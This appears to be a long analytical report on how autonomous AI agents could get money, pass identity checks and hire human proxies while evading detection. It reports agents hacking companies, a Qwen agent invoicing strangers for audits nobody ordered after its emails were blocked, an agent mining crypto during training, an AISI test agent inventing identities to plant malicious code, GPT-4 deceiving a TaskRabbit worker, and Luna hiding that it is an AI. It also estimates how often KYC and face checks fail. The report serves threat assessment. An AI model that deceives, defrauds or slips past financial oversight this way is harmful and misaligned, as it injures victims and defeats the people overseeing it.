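A thief doesn't have to produce work that a client will accept, and break-ins have become cheap. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story published in Claims Journal, describes a hacker who wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and left the rest to AI agents. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. The campaign cost roughly $5,000 in model access, or $50 per success.

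At that price the campaign would break even if break-ins brought in $50 on average. Nobody outside the campaign knows whether they did. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, and one victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the site they had entered held only product support information. Other campaigns clearly stole valuable data. The security firm Gambit documented one in September in which agents breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. But a stolen card record brings in money only when someone uses or buys it, and in all these cases a human criminal was there to handle the proceeds.

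In December 2025, Anthropic published a simulation of agents stealing from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. An agent would receive money stolen this way directly. Agents examined 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws and found two that a thief could have exploited, for a total of $3,694. Using GPT-5 cost $3,476, so a thief would barely have broken even, but models have improved greatly since then.

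An agent can also steal computing power and use it to make money. An experimental agent called ROME tried to do this during its training by mining cryptocurrency.

Fraud needs less technical skill, and some agents turn to it without being told to break the law. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, an agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software. It sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to Stripe, a payments company that emails invoices on its customers' behalf. Through Stripe, it billed 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for audits they had not ordered. An agent running on Grok 4.5 sent $81 of similar invoices after repeatedly emailing job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a public forum.

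Nobody paid. The recipients complained, one job seeker started a public discussion of the spam, and the company stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. The fraud lasted less than the trial's 72 hours. If someone had paid, the money would have gone into a Stripe account that the company had opened and could close.

Theft therefore costs little, which helps meet the break-even condition, but it carries a high risk of discovery. Each victim has a reason to investigate, unlike a disappointed buyer of mugs. Theft can also be discovered without a victim noticing first. In the October campaign, a security researcher found the hacker's control software exposed on the internet and watched the break-ins as they happened.

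### What a crypto wallet changes

An agent can keep money from any of these sources in a crypto wallet without passing a bank's identity check, and the network that records the transfers cannot close the wallet. Some services already sell model access for cryptocurrency, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* lists new payment systems, such as x402 and Google's AP2, that could let software pay without a person approving each purchase. An agent could in principle earn, save and pay for its own model without using a bank.

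The wallet is less useful outside that circle. To pay most landlords, laboratories or employees, the agent has to convert its holdings into bank money, and the exchanges that do this usually check their customers' identities. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that in 2013 US regulators classed exchanges as money transmitters, but not people who merely hold or spend digital money. The regulated step is therefore the conversion into bank money. An agent needs a person, a false identity or a lenient exchange to complete it, and the section on identity checks discusses how hard that is.

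Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it, but its price can fall by a third in a few months, which is a problem for anyone with regular bills. Stablecoins avoid this problem because the company that issues them promises to redeem each one for a fixed amount, usually a dollar. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze the coins at any address, and do so when police ask. An agent that saves in stablecoins therefore doesn't need a bank to give it an account, but a private company can still suddenly make its savings worthless.

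Most crypto networks also publish every transfer permanently. The record shows addresses instead of names, but once an investigator connects one address to a crime, anyone can follow the rest of the money's path. Someone who examines the payments a year after a theft may still trace them to the agent's server.

Many sellers don't take cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that it lacks significant traction in payments generally. The survey describes payments by agents as promising, because fees are low and the system does not assume a human owner, and it mentions pilot projects by traditional finance companies. But it says supporters still have to show, with numbers, that crypto serves agents better than ordinary payment systems do.

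Counting agent transactions would not show how much real trade agents do, because software can move money between its owner's accounts at almost no cost. The only income in the Bottleneck Labs trial was $5 that the Grok agent had paid itself, which a count of payments would have recorded as a sale. To measure real trade, an analyst would have to exclude transfers between one owner's accounts and purchases by the agent's developer, then check how many of the remaining buyers came back.

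An agent with a sponsor can avoid all this by using an ordinary bank account, as the agents in the Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs trials did.

### Hundreds of dollars, a payroll and a factory

A few hundred dollars buys several weeks of a cheap model and a small server. An agent cannot yet reliably earn that much from honest work after costs, but it has many other ways to get the money, such as one sympathetic donor, a sponsor who doesn't check the card statement, or a handful of profitable break-ins. Agents are also getting closer to earning it honestly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. Needing a few hundred dollars already doesn't constrain most capable agents, and an assessor should not count on it to stop any of them.

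Earning enough to cover a payroll is much harder. The freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour, so ten people working full time at that rate would cost around $35,000 a month. The best agent on *Vending-Bench 2* made about $1,250 a month, before model costs. Paying ten freelancers would therefore take 28 equally successful vending machines. Running more copies of the agent helps only once each copy's business is profitable, and only until the copies start competing for the same customers.

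Theft could cover a payroll, but not safely for long. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent clears $500 from each successful break-in and that each one carries a 1% risk of fatal discovery. It would need 70 break-ins a month to cover the payroll. Its chance of surviving the first month would be about 49%, and of surviving a year about one in 4,600. A single large theft would reduce this accumulated risk but attract a much bigger investigation. At present, then, the need to meet a payroll constrains most agents that have no sponsor and want to stay hidden. The most likely exceptions are agents that get lucky with a gift or a token, and agents that need the staff for only a few weeks.

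Building a factory costs anywhere from millions of dollars for a small chemical plant to billions for a chip plant. No agent has honestly earned anything close to these amounts. Investors and banks routinely provide such sums, but they want an owner they can sue, accounts they can inspect and assets they can seize. So an agent would need a company with credible people in charge.

Thieves have occasionally stolen enough to pay for a factory. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI publicly named them within a week, and investigators around the world began tracing the coins. North Korea's government protected the hackers while they tried to convert the coins into usable money. An agent without that protection would have to spend stolen billions on land, equipment and contractors over several years while police traced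 the payments. An agent sponsored by a large company doesn't have this problem, because it can include the factory in the company's budget.

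## Identity checks

An agent that has money still needs somebody to accept it as a customer. A person selling mugs may not care who is buying, but banks and exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into bank money have to check their customers' identities. How much these checks hinder an agent depends mostly on how much they require from a real person.

### Five kinds of check

| Check, weakest first | Who asks for it | What an agent without a sponsor lacks |
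|---|---|---|
| Email address or phone number | Almost every website | Nothing for email, sometimes an identity document for a phone number |
| Image of an identity document | Some marketplaces and payment companies | A genuine document |
| Document matched to a live face | Many banks and exchanges that open accounts online | A document and a face to go with it |
| State-backed digital identity | Public services, and banks in some countries | A person whom the state has enrolled |
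| Presence in person | Passport offices, notaries and some bank branches | A body |

Email providers generally have no legal duty to find out who their users are. Phone numbers are a little harder to get because many countries, though not Britain or the United States, require shops to record a buyer's identity document before activating a SIM card.

An agent can do a lot with only an email address. In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI security test reached the open internet. The news site DHInsights reports that one of them invented an online identity, then a second to vouch for the first, and tried to slip malicious code into software that real developers maintain. A human reviewer caught the malicious code by reading it. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute then worked with GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove what the agent left behind and warn affected users.

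Banks, crypto companies and some other businesses must identify their customers from reliable and independent documents, data or information, according to *Horizon Scan*, a December 2025 study of AI and deepfakes by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF is an intergovernmental body that sets the anti-money-laundering standards that most countries write into law. The US rule, which *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites, requires banks to have procedures that give them a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. These rules set a standard but leave much of the method to the firm. One bank may require a live face check while another accepts a document, and an agent can look for the more lenient bank.

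Some financial services don't check identity at all. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts banks, where software can't simply become a customer, with trading programs on public crypto networks, which deal with any wallet. The section on computing power covers the separate rules for cloud customers.

With a state-backed digital identity, an authority establishes who a person is once, and the person then proves it with a key, usually on a phone, instead of showing documents. Mobile driving licences and the European Union's identity wallet are examples. Sweden's BankID, which was an obstacle for the café agent Mona (see the section on permits), does a similar job. Banks are starting to rely on such credentials, and AMLP Forum notes that US regulators have confirmed banks can use qualifying government-issued ones to verify customers. No framework now in force extends to AI agents, according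 to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). An agent would therefore have to borrow a credential from an enrolled person or steal one.

Software can produce an email address, a picture of a document or a face on a screen, and is getting better at all three. To pass the last two checks in the table, an AI agent needs a human proxy, so the strength of those checks depends on how easily it can find one.

### What agents managed in tests

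UK AISI tested agents on an identity check that uses a document and a face as part of RepliBench, published in April 2025. RepliBench has 20 evaluations in four areas: obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto new machines, obtaining money and computing power, and keeping control of the machines afterwards. The tests ran in a sandbox, with outside services simulated where possible.

UK AISI tested seven leading models on 20 evaluations. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the evaluations, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeded on only 7% of independent attempts would reach 50% over ten. But an agent that can retry safely in the real world has the same advantage.

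The models did well on websites with clear forms. They could navigate cloud companies' sites, rent machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. Every model completely failed the KYC task, which asked for a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card, good enough to fool a simple automated check. Many of the cards looked like crude drawings. UK AISI concluded that, without human help, agents would face significant barriers to accessing the traditional financial system. But it expected scores on this task to improve substantially, because better image generators had appeared after the tests.

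The later rise in success rates to 60% comes from 11 of the 20 evaluations. Two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI found that leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but it published one combined figure for the 11 evaluations, so it is unclear whether any model had begun to pass the identity check. None of the posts that AISI had listed by 26 October 2026 announced newer RepliBench scores.

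Image generators have improved so much since early 2025 that an assessor should assume a capable agent would now pass the simulated check. Passing wouldn't show that the agent could open a real bank account, because a bank can also compare the application with earlier ones, look up the address and telephone the applicant. A bank can report suspected fraud, whereas a failed attempt in the sandbox has no consequences. The test can therefore estimate s, the chance of success per attempt, but not d, the chance of fatal discovery.

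### How often real checks fail

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven commercial document-checking systems on genuine identity documents from two states and on fakes that its investigators supplied. Only two systems accepted few enough fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and one of those accepted nearly 5.7%, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another system accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A fourth rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

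Checks for a live face did better. The department tested 18 systems that try to distinguish a real person in front of the camera from an imitation. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that four met the department's standard for stopping attacks. One of the four stopped every attack, and another let through 1.7%.

These rates show how much a second check can add. If a document check accepts 5.7% of fakes, a face check accepts 1.7%, and the two are independent, an impostor passes both about once in 1,000 attempts. If each attempt also carries a 1% risk of fatal discovery, a figure chosen for illustration, the impostor's chance of ever getting through is about 9% by the formula s/(s + d). With only the document check that accepts 13.8% of fakes, it is 93%.

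An agent that made better fakes than the investigators' would have a better than 9% chance of success, and one that kept sending the same poor fake might never succeed. If the firm did nothing about rejected applications, the risk per attempt might be 0.1% instead of 1%, and the chance of eventually beating both checks would rise from 9% to 49%.

A firm can also buy a good system and then ignore its result. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025) describes a covert test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government. GAO invented people and applied for subsidised health insurance in their names on the federal marketplace. Its four applicants for 2024 had Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. According to Roll Call's *ACA marketplace allowed fake enrollees, possible fraud, GAO says* (2025), they failed an identity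 check at sign-up, but the marketplace approved them after GAO sent false documents. The Washington Times reports that officials accepted one applicant's income based on documents that GAO had never sent.

GAO applied for 2025 health insurance in 20 invented names, and the marketplace initially approved 19. It later cancelled one because GAO hadn't sent documents. The other 18 were still covered in September, with combined subsidies of more than $10,000 a month. GAO warns that its results don't generalise to all enrolment, and a bank's checks may differ from a health insurance marketplace's. The sample is also small. Even if each application carried a 10% risk of a discovery that would end the scheme, GAO would have had about a one in eight chance of seeing none in 20. But GAO made its counterfeits with publicly available hardware, software and materials, so an attempt probably cost little.

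Criminals have passed banks' checks too. FATF reports that in one country, criminals combined details of victims and suspects into invented customers, opened bank accounts in those names and got past facial recognition. In another case, investigators traced the proceeds of an investment fraud to crypto wallets, but false identities made it harder to find out who owned the wallets. A live conversation doesn't reliably prove identity either. In a third case, criminals used deepfakes of senior executives on a video call and tricked a company's finance chief into transferring $25 million, of which the authorities froze only part.

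FATF's study describes cases but doesn't report how many applications the criminals made for each account they opened, what they spent, or what share of such accounts the banks later found. FATF's next update on crypto crime, in July 2026, described the misuse of AI, including deepfakes and synthetic identities, as growing at scale, according to AML Intelligence (2026).

British figures are more precise but have a similar gap. Cifas, a nonprofit, runs the national database in which banks and other members record fraud. Its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* reports nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, up 9% on a year earlier. About 88,000 of them (68%) targeted bank accounts and cards. The database can't include false accounts that nobody noticed, so it doesn't show how often checks fail or what share of false accounts banks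 eventually catch.

Reports of false identities fell by 35% in the same period, while impersonations that used the victim's real address rose by 12%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*. Cases linked to money mules, people who let others move money through their accounts, rose by 69%. Either banks have become worse at spotting invented identities or criminals increasingly prefer real ones. If criminals do prefer real identities, an agent without a sponsor also has reason to steal one or rent one from its owner.

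### After the account is open

Banks keep monitoring an account after the customer passes the identity check at sign-up. Financial intelligence units, the agencies that collect banks' reports of suspicious payments, have published signs to look for. FATF mentions money that leaves as soon as it arrives, an internet address that doesn't fit the customer, one device behind several supposedly separate customers, and a high rate of rejected payments. A shared device links an agent's accounts just as a shared payment card does.

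Monitoring can also lead to a second identity check. In one of FATF's examples, a company had passed its first check, but the financial institution later noticed that its payments were odd in size, timing and number, and asked for photographs of its premises. Software found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit sent earlier by another high-risk customer, whose attempt had failed, and this match helped to expose the company.

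How long the agent needs the account therefore matters as much as whether it can open one. In the earlier invented example, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of fatal discovery, so the agent eventually opens an account 83% of the time. Suppose that the bank closes such accounts at a rate of 10% a month, that one closure in five leads to fatal discovery, and that the agent otherwise opens a replacement, which again fails fatally 17% of the time. Its monthly risk of fatal discovery is then:

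0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.17 ≈ 0.034

Once the agent has opened an account, its chance of lasting twelve months is about 66%. Its chance of opening one in the first place is 83%, so its overall chance of holding an account for a year is 55%. That would fall to about 40% if half of closures led to fatal discovery instead of a fifth. The bank could achieve this without closing more accounts, by passing more of what it finds to the police and other banks.

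In GAO's test, the marketplace cancelled one of 19 approved enrolments in about nine months, or roughly 0.6% a month. A bank should do better, because its monitors can see more activity in an account that moves money than they could in an insurance policy. But banks design their monitoring largely to find money laundering, and an account used to pay one modest server bill each month doesn't look much like that. An agent that had to pay ten freelancers, or convert the proceeds of a large theft into bank deposits, would attract more attention.

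An agent without a sponsor can put off needing a bank by keeping its money in a crypto wallet and using services that ask only for an email address. Once it needs an account, a bank that accepts a document image and rarely investigates would delay it a little. A bank that matches the document to a live face, follows up rejected applications and monitors the account afterwards would probably stop most agents that have no human proxy. An agent misusing its sponsor's account doesn't have to pass the checks for opening one, so the bank's only protection is monitoring.

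### Know your agent

Ordinary identity checks also block agents whose owners are willing to take responsibility for them. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ask who the customer is when an agent controls an account. It could be whoever deployed the agent, the company that made the model or the developer of the software around it. "Know your agent" proposals would resolve this by tying each agent to an accountable person or firm.

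Gong says a firm dealing with an agent should check five things: who operates it and which legal person is responsible for it, what it can do, what its owner allows it to do, which instruction led to a particular action, and who can stop it or put things right. The firm should also keep checking, because an agent's model and tools can change after approval. Under the scheme Mao and colleagues outline, whoever deploys an agent passes a KYC check at deployment, and the company that hosts the agent monitors its payments. The agent itself has no regulated status, which fits current law because no jurisdiction licenses agents as financial institutions.

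*Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that this is the only workable approach for now, because an agent can't bear legal liability. Existing registries can help a service locate an agent and confirm that its entry is valid, but they don't show which human must pay for the damage it does.

Identity checks look technically manageable. *How to Count AIs* compares an agent's credential with the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, and estimates that each check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The comparison also suggests that a credential wouldn't show that an agent is trustworthy, since a website certificate shows that a site controls its domain name, and plenty of fraudulent sites have one.

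*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system for China that is meant to make agents traceable without making their owners' names public. The police ministry verifies a person once and keeps the record of their identity. A second state body records which agents belong to that person, under a reference number. Connecting an agent to a name requires both records. The owner can add another agent by registering its key, without being verified again. The paper concedes that this convenience weakens the protection against straw principals, people who register agents that somebody else controls. A straw principal could register many agents after passing a single check.

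Such schemes would help most with agents that have sponsors. An honest business could get its agent an account without pretending that a human was at the keyboard. A seller could see that an agent was authorised to spend only $200 and refuse an order for $2,000, which would limit how much of its sponsor's money the agent could misuse. A member of Parliament's office could have checked whether Hannah Fry had authorised the letter that Cass signed with her name. Anyone harmed by an agent would know which sponsor to contact.

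Identity checks for AI agents are still mostly proposals. Vietnam has a draft law that would link software to the identity of its owner or manager, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on agent identity. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, neither would let an outsider check in real time whether an agent is acting within the authority its owner gave it. *AI Identity* lists further problems that no current technology or rule solves, including how to assign responsibility when one agent passes work to others. Registration by itself also proves little. Gong cites two studies that found many entries in an early agent registry on the Ethereum crypto network were placeholders with no active agent behind them.

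A dishonest agent could avoid registering by presenting itself as a person and applying through the same form as before. Number plates work on cars because a police officer can see when one is missing, but an unregistered agent filling in a web form can look much like a human customer. To refuse unregistered agents, a service would have to make its human customers prove that they are human. This would bring back the document and face checks, with the same error rates and an extra burden on everybody.

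Registration might still raise the risk of detection for agents that avoid it. If most honest agents carried credentials, a customer who claimed to be human but answered at four in the morning and filled in forms in two seconds would stand out more than now, when a legitimate business's unregistered agent might behave the same way. A bank could investigate that customer without troubling the rest. This depends on many honest owners registering, and they have little reason to until banks and sellers offer registered agents something that unregistered ones can't get.

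## Hiring people to act on the agent's behalf

An agent that cannot pass a bank's face check can look for a person willing to take it on the agent's behalf. It can also hire people to collect parcels, let in an electrician or attend a meeting. The lack of a body therefore limits an agent only if such people are hard to find, do the job badly or soon reveal the agent's involvement.

### What a proxy supplies

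An agent can hire a person to do physical work, appear somewhere in person, pass a face check, sign a document or put their name on an account. Physical work and appearances can be hired by the hour, and a courier's involvement can end once the box is delivered. A face check takes only minutes at sign-up, though the bank may ask for another later. Signing a document commits the signer to its terms. Lending a name is the most serious of these, because the name stays on the account for as long as the account exists, and that person receives the tax forms and any police inquiries.

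Proxies also differ in how much they know. An unwitting proxy believes an ordinary story about the job. A paid, incurious proxy may notice inconsistencies in the story but takes the money. A committed proxy knows what the agent is doing and wants it to succeed, perhaps out of belief or affection, and may also become its sponsor.

Unwitting proxies are the easiest to find, but they may leave or call the police once they learn the truth. Incurious proxies are harder to shock, but after an arrest they can give information in exchange for a shorter sentence. Estimates of how many people would become committed proxies are mostly guesswork. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, enough users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some people clearly grow attached to models, but complaining to a company is much easier than letting an agent use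 one's name.

### The TaskRabbit episode

The best-known case of an AI system using a human proxy dates from early 2023, when METR tested GPT-4 before its release. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked whether he was messaging a robot. The researchers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and he solved the CAPTCHA.

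OpenAI described the exchange in the safety report it published with GPT-4, but many retellings left out how much the researchers had helped. GPT-4 could not operate a web browser, so a researcher used the website for it. The researchers also came up with the idea of using TaskRabbit. The model came up with the excuse itself, so the episode is fair evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a stranger in a short chat. It is very weak evidence that the model could have found and hired him by itself.

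### A marketplace for agents

Agents no longer need a researcher to operate a hiring website for them. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a marketplace where agents hire people. A program can search for workers, post a job and release the payment without loading a web page. According to Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), early jobs included checking that a shop's address existed, holding up a street sign for a photo and watering a tree.

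For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch. The listings had 12,049 openings in total, because some were for hundreds of people to follow a social media account. The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of listings offered less than $10.

The site reported 539,000 workers, or about 45 for every place. Listings drew about 51,000 applications by the paper's count, with a median of 29 per listing. The paper's breakdown by type of employer adds up to only about 30,000, but even that is more than two applications per place.

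Few applications succeeded. Only 37 listings had the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no place filled. Across the site, employers had filled between 1% and 2.5% of the places, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. Some employers probably got work done without paying. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. A reporter also earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

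These figures reflect the employers more than the workers. The employer chooses whom to hire, and many of those who posted in the first two weeks were probably just curious. Two of them offered about a million dollars as a joke. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* reports a founder's claim of 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks. That is four cents per user, which fits a site with many people looking for work and very little work available. An agent that seriously wanted an errand done, and paid for it, would have found applicants easily. We don't know how often they would have done the job properly, because so few were hired.

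Some listings openly sought help with fraud. One employer paid $12 to $15 for each new email account, and one of his listings drew 87 applications. Another offered $60 an hour for a software engineer to impersonate someone in job interviews and daily team meetings, and 72 people applied for a related job from the same employer. A listing that paid $150 for each verified account on a financial platform drew 35 applications. Five listings offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency for registering with exchanges and similar platforms and completing the KYC check.

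The KYC task that every model in RepliBench failed was therefore priced on this site at between $3 and $150. These are only asking prices, and nobody knows how many applicants went through with it or how long the accounts lasted. But for an agent with a few hundred dollars, the price of hiring someone to pass the identity check is unlikely to be the obstacle.

The marketplace seems to have had no moderation in its first weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple filters that would have caught 52 listings with one false alarm. They wrote the filters after labelling the same listings, so the filters would probably do worse on new ones. A careful employer could also reword a request to evade them. Still, a marketplace that investigated the listings its filters caught would make fraudulent hiring riskier as well as slower.

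### Who is doing the hiring?

Of the 303 listings, 99 came through channels meant for software. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound on automated posting, because a program can also operate the ordinary website. Autonomous agents may have posted fewer than 99, because a person can write a short script that posts 20 jobs, or watch an agent draft them and approve each one.

The researchers found strong signs that software had posted many of the listings. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that exists only on the poster's computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. But these signs don't show who chose the goal. Jurist notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or developer that connected it.

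A few listings look more like an agent's own idea. One poster wanted someone to meet a particular person outside a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another offered $90 for a robot shell design and explained, "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar treat such cases as only suggestive because a human may have been behind them. The clear abuse in their data came from human operators.

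Workers had even less information than the researchers about whether an agent had posted a job. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. Anyone who did one of those jobs for an agent might not have known it.

### A shop with an AI manager

Projects longer than an errand need people who come back every day. An AI agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since it opened in April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders of Andon Labs signed the lease, put $100,000 in a bank account, and gave Luna a debit card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was cheaper than Anthropic's best model at the time.

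Recruitment went smoothly. According to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, Luna wrote a job advertisement, received over 100 applications and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. It hired two. RetailWire reports that the interviews lasted five to 15 minutes and that Luna did most of the talking.

Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It told Andon Labs that disclosing this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant asked why the camera was off, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face," according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Felix Johnson, who took one of the jobs, had been wary because he often saw AI scams on the site where he found the ad.

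A painter whom Luna commissioned to do a mural also believed at first that the client was human. The painter finished the mural even after learning the truth, but later told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam" and that they objected to AI on principle.

Luna was worse at managing people than at finding them. It booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday before checking whether anyone could be there. It forgot to schedule staff for the opening day, and later in April its scheduling errors closed the shop for three days. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with a drop-down menu.

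In August, Luna dismissed an employee for the first time. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee had also left the shop closed for hours and had bought snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew its permission.

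The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, citing an article in *Der Spiegel*, reports that after about four months the shop had taken in some $25,000 from 800 items, while model use alone had cost about $26,000. About $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained. The real loss is almost certainly larger than $38,000, because the balance must leave out some of the shop's costs. A fall of $38,000 with $25,000 coming in means that the shop spent $63,000. The model and four months' rent at $7,500 a month would account for $56,000 of that. The remaining $7,000 would not pay two full-time employees for one month at their wages of $22 to $24 an hour, let alone buy any stock.

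Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company also opened Luna's bank and email accounts and still approves large purchases. So an applicant who accepted a job from Luna was trusting an established company that would owe them their wages. An agent with no sponsor would have to recruit without that reassurance. It could hire freelancers by the job, but it would probably have more trouble finding people willing to open a shop every morning for an employer they can't identify.

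The staff also made up for some of Luna's weaknesses. They put price tags on the goods even though Luna wanted customers to ask for prices by phone. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. An assessor shouldn't expect poor scheduling to hold agents back for long. Good employees can make up for a manager's forgetfulness for months, and Luna's forgetfulness is a fault of one model, which Andon Labs plans to replace as better ones appear.

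### North Korea's remote workers

North Korean programmers have faced almost the same problem as an agent. They can do a job over the internet, but an American company won't knowingly hire them. To get the job they need an American's name, an American bank account and a local address where the employer can send a laptop. People in the United States have supplied all of these. Some ran laptop farms, keeping employers' computers switched on in their homes so that the programmers could use them from abroad while appearing to be in the country.

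Three criminal cases show the scale. The figures come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) and the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) and *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* (2026).

| Helper | Identities used | Firms deceived | Revenue | When it ran | Prison term |
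|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona | 68 | 311 | Over $17 million | Several years, until a search in October 2023 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | Over 80 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | About 2021 to October 2024 | 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko, Ukraine | Up to 871 managed | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 2021 to May 2024 | 60 months |

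The two schemes whose starting dates are known each ran for about three years or more. Investigators may have known about them for part of that time, so the schemes may have fooled the companies for longer than they stayed hidden from investigators. Many of the deceived companies were large, and Chapman's victims included an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. The remote workers also applied to two US government agencies, mostly without success, which suggests that stricter checks on applicants help.

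The Wangs and four other American helpers received nearly $700,000 in total, only about 14% of the revenue. That averages a little over $30,000 a year each. The two Wangs were sentenced to nine years and nearly eight years in prison for the work.

The case also weakens the earlier conclusion that an agent in hiding would struggle to meet a payroll. The Wang scheme brought in over $100,000 a month, about three times the cost of ten full-time freelancers. The money came from salaried jobs. Unlike a freelancer's client, an employer pays every month without judging each piece of work separately. A capable agent could do much of the programming. If it found people to lend it names and addresses, it could earn enough by fraud to meet a payroll without breaking into anything.

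The comparison is imperfect because North Korea is a state sponsor that has deployed thousands of trained workers and can protect them from arrest. Eight of the people indicted in the Wang case are still at large. When police shut down one laptop farm, North Korea loses some income but can use another farm, whereas an agent without a sponsor might lose everything it has.

The programmers are also human, which helps them win trust. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet his overseas partners, including a former classmate who he knew was North Korean. An agent can't meet a nervous helper in person or call on an old friendship. It also has to get through job interviews and team meetings. It might use a synthetic face and voice, or pay someone to attend, as the RentAHuman employer tried to do, but each extra person costs money and knows something about the scheme.

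Some differences favour the agent. It can hold several jobs at once, and its copies don't defect or need to be paid a share of the salary. Other schemes that police never caught may also have run for longer.

### How proxies fail

A helper has many chances to cheat a distant employer. For a small errand, an agent can protect itself by paying several people to do the same thing. If half of all workers never do the job, hiring three at $25 each gives an 88% chance that at least one of them does. But the agent then has to work out which reports are true, and three people know about the errand instead of one. Duplication works much less well for a long job such as managing a shop, since an agent can't rent three shops in case two of the managers don't show up.

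People also quit or fail to turn up. To replace the employee it dismissed, Luna chose a candidate who had missed the original interview. A legitimate shop can survive a few closed days, but an agent that needs someone to be home for a delivery or to restart a machine may lose weeks of work.

Helpers also tell other people about their work. The painter and Johnson both spoke to reporters, the painter despite fearing that Luna might retaliate. Andon Labs wanted publicity, so this did no harm. An agent in hiding could ask for secrecy, but the request would make an honest worker wonder why.

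Arresting a helper does the most damage, because helpers keep equipment and records. Investigators who searched Chapman's home found over 90 laptops, with notes identifying the company and stolen identity linked to each. In October 2024, investigators in the Wang case searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The Justice Department seized Didenko's website, where overseas workers could buy or rent identities, and redirected all its traffic to the FBI, including visits from returning customers.

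The Wang case allows a very rough estimate of this risk. Six helpers worked for about three and a half years before the searches. That is one discovery in about 250 helper-months, or a 0.4% chance of discovery per helper per month. At that rate, an agent with one helper would have about a 95% chance of going undiscovered for a year, and an agent with ten helpers about 62%. The estimate is too low if some of the six helpers joined late, and too high if many similar schemes were never discovered. It also assumes that one arrest exposes everyone, which was roughly true here because the helpers shared a manager.

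Criminal law can deter the people an agent needs, even though it can't deter the agent itself. Long prison sentences probably raise the amount an agent must pay someone who knows he is helping with a crime, and they give a helper who has doubts a reason to go to the police early. They do little to deter someone who doesn't know that he is helping with a crime.

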